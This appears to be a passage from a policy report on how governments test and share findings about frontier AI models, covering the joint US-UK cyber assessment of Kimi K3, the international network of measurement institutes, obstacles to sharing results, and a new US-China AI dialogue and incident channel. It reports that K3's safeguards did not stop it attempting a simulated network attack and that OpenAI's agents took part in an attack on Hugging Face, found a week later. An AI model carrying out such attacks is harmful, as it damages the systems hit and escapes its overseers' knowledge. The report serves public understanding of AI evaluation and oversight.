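Early access is still useful as a forecast of what free models will soon be able to do. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent drew a different lesson in November, calling the American technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But a lead does not fix vulnerable systems by itself. A hospital that has not installed last year's security fixes is exposed to a model four months behind the frontier as well as to the newest one.

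The think tank CNAS wants the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese model release. 虎嗅's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026) translates the CNAS report into Chinese, with a preface that calls it a product of confrontational thinking. Three days is enough for automated question sets and perhaps a few attempts to attack a simulated network, but far too short for any trial with people, so the first verdict on biological risk would be little more than a guess.

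### Joint testing by the United States and Britain

In the fastest public example so far, the two governments' testers published their findings a week after a model's release. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its parameters by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July.

The cooperation is based on a memorandum that the American and British governments signed on 1 April 2024. It committed their institutes to at least one joint exercise on a publicly available model and to exploring staff exchanges. The institutes tested OpenAI's o1 together later that year. With Kimi K3, they could combine a British simulated network with an American method of scoring models.

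On average, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on The Last Ones, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. Its true success rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 40%, but the result shows that a model intended for free download could complete the attack only about three months after Mythos Preview first did. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any part of the attack.

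The testers also tested K3 on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the leading American models scored 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 never produced the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code, while the leading models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

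Assessing K3 so quickly limited what the two institutes could learn. The way Moonshot hosted the model restricted which tests they could run, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone. They called the assessment preliminary.

### The wider network

Ten members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network has since dropped "safety" from its name, as the American and British institutes did, and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. NIST reports that the network has published a list of key practices and open questions.

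The network mostly works on how to test AI models. For its first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean experts tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on general knowledge, made-up answers and performance in several languages. An open-weight model suited this because every member could run it. Testing those subjects also didn't require anyone to reveal secrets.

The national institutes differ a good deal:

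- **Japan** opened its institute in February 2024, inside a government agency that also works on cybersecurity. It has published guides to evaluating AI systems and to attacking them as a test.
- **Singapore** gave the job to a research centre at Nanyang Technological University in May 2024. Its testers have paid particular attention to languages other than English.
- **Canada** launched its institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. Its initials are CAISI, the same as the American centre's between June 2025 and autumn 2026.
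- **France** announced its institute in January 2025. It links existing bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency, and the government's secretariat for defence and national security helps to steer it.
- **Australia** announced in November 2025 that it would set up an institute early the following year.

Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States also belong, with New Zealand, to the Five Eyes intelligence partnership. It has secure ways of sharing classified material, which a network of civilian institutes lacks. The Five Eyes' public work on AI has mostly been advice. In April 2024, for example, the NSA and cyber agencies from all five countries published guidance on deploying AI systems securely. The partners have not publicly said that they exchange classified test results on particular models.

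### What blocks sharing

Suppose the NSA finds that an unreleased American model exceeds the agency's classified threshold. The NSA could tell GCHQ through intelligence channels, but it could not easily tell the whole network, which includes Kenya and the European Union. Even a warning without details might reveal that the model exists, and any explanation might reveal the secret tasks used to test it. Allies that received the warning would then have to decide how much to tell their own civilian testers.

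Commercial secrecy hinders sharing between governments even when nothing is classified. A developer that gives American testers a model without safeguards has not agreed to let a laboratory in Singapore see it. Each extra recipient increases the risk that the model or details of its weaknesses will leak. Governments could ask developers to agree in advance to share results with named allies, but a developer that objects can withhold its model, as Anthropic reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 from the British institute.

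Governments that share findings also compete with each other. An American warning about a Chinese model is useful to a bank in Jakarta, but it also promotes American products, and the bank cannot easily separate the warning from the promotion. Political alliances add to the suspicion. In November 2026 a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about an AI declaration that the United States had reportedly signed with nine other countries. A spokeswoman replied that countries should not draw ideological lines in AI or form closed, exclusive circles, according to 界面's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理，不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026).

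States without a frontier developer have the least access to models. They have no unreleased models to offer in exchange and little leverage over companies abroad. They can test publicly sold products, with the safeguards on, or open-weight models. The open-weight models, which they can examine most closely, are often Chinese, and the Chinese models are also among the cheapest to adopt. For such a state, a published American or British test method may be more useful than a published score, because its own testers can repeat the test in the languages its citizens use.

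### The channel between Washington and Beijing

China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during a round of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On 25 September, after Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington, the White House announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for communicating about incidents. China confirmed both the next day.

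ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the announcements from the White House and China's State Council, which are nearly identical apart from the vocabulary. The White House wrote of a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while the State Council wrote "AI" each time. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and the State Council promised it "in November 2026".

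Officials have since stressed different purposes. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The channel would let each country promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models, according to Report's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026), which cites the official text of the speech. Xi spoke more broadly when he met Trump again in Shenzhen on 19 November, calling for the two countries to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

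After that meeting, Bessent also said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This is his account, and he did not describe any way to check that either side complies.

An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American laboratory's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials might take it for an attack by the US government. American officials could quickly call to explain what had happened. But a government can only pass on what it knows, and OpenAI discovered its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack only a week after it ended. A government that had ordered an attack could also use the channel to claim it was an accident, so the other side would want evidence such as the agents' logs. In mid-November, the two governments still had to settle how the channel would work,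 according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*.

Sharing test methods is more delicate. Advice on isolating agents during a test helps both governments and reveals little sensitive information. The test tasks are harder to share without spoiling the test, and techniques for bringing out a model's full hacking ability would also help an attacker.

The two sides set the next exchange for 27 November and were preparing for it through the trade talks, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report published beforehand, which therefore cannot confirm that the officials met. Because the preparations ran through the trade talks, disputes over other subjects could disrupt the dialogue. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, over Beijing's objections, and the two countries' trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits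 Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.
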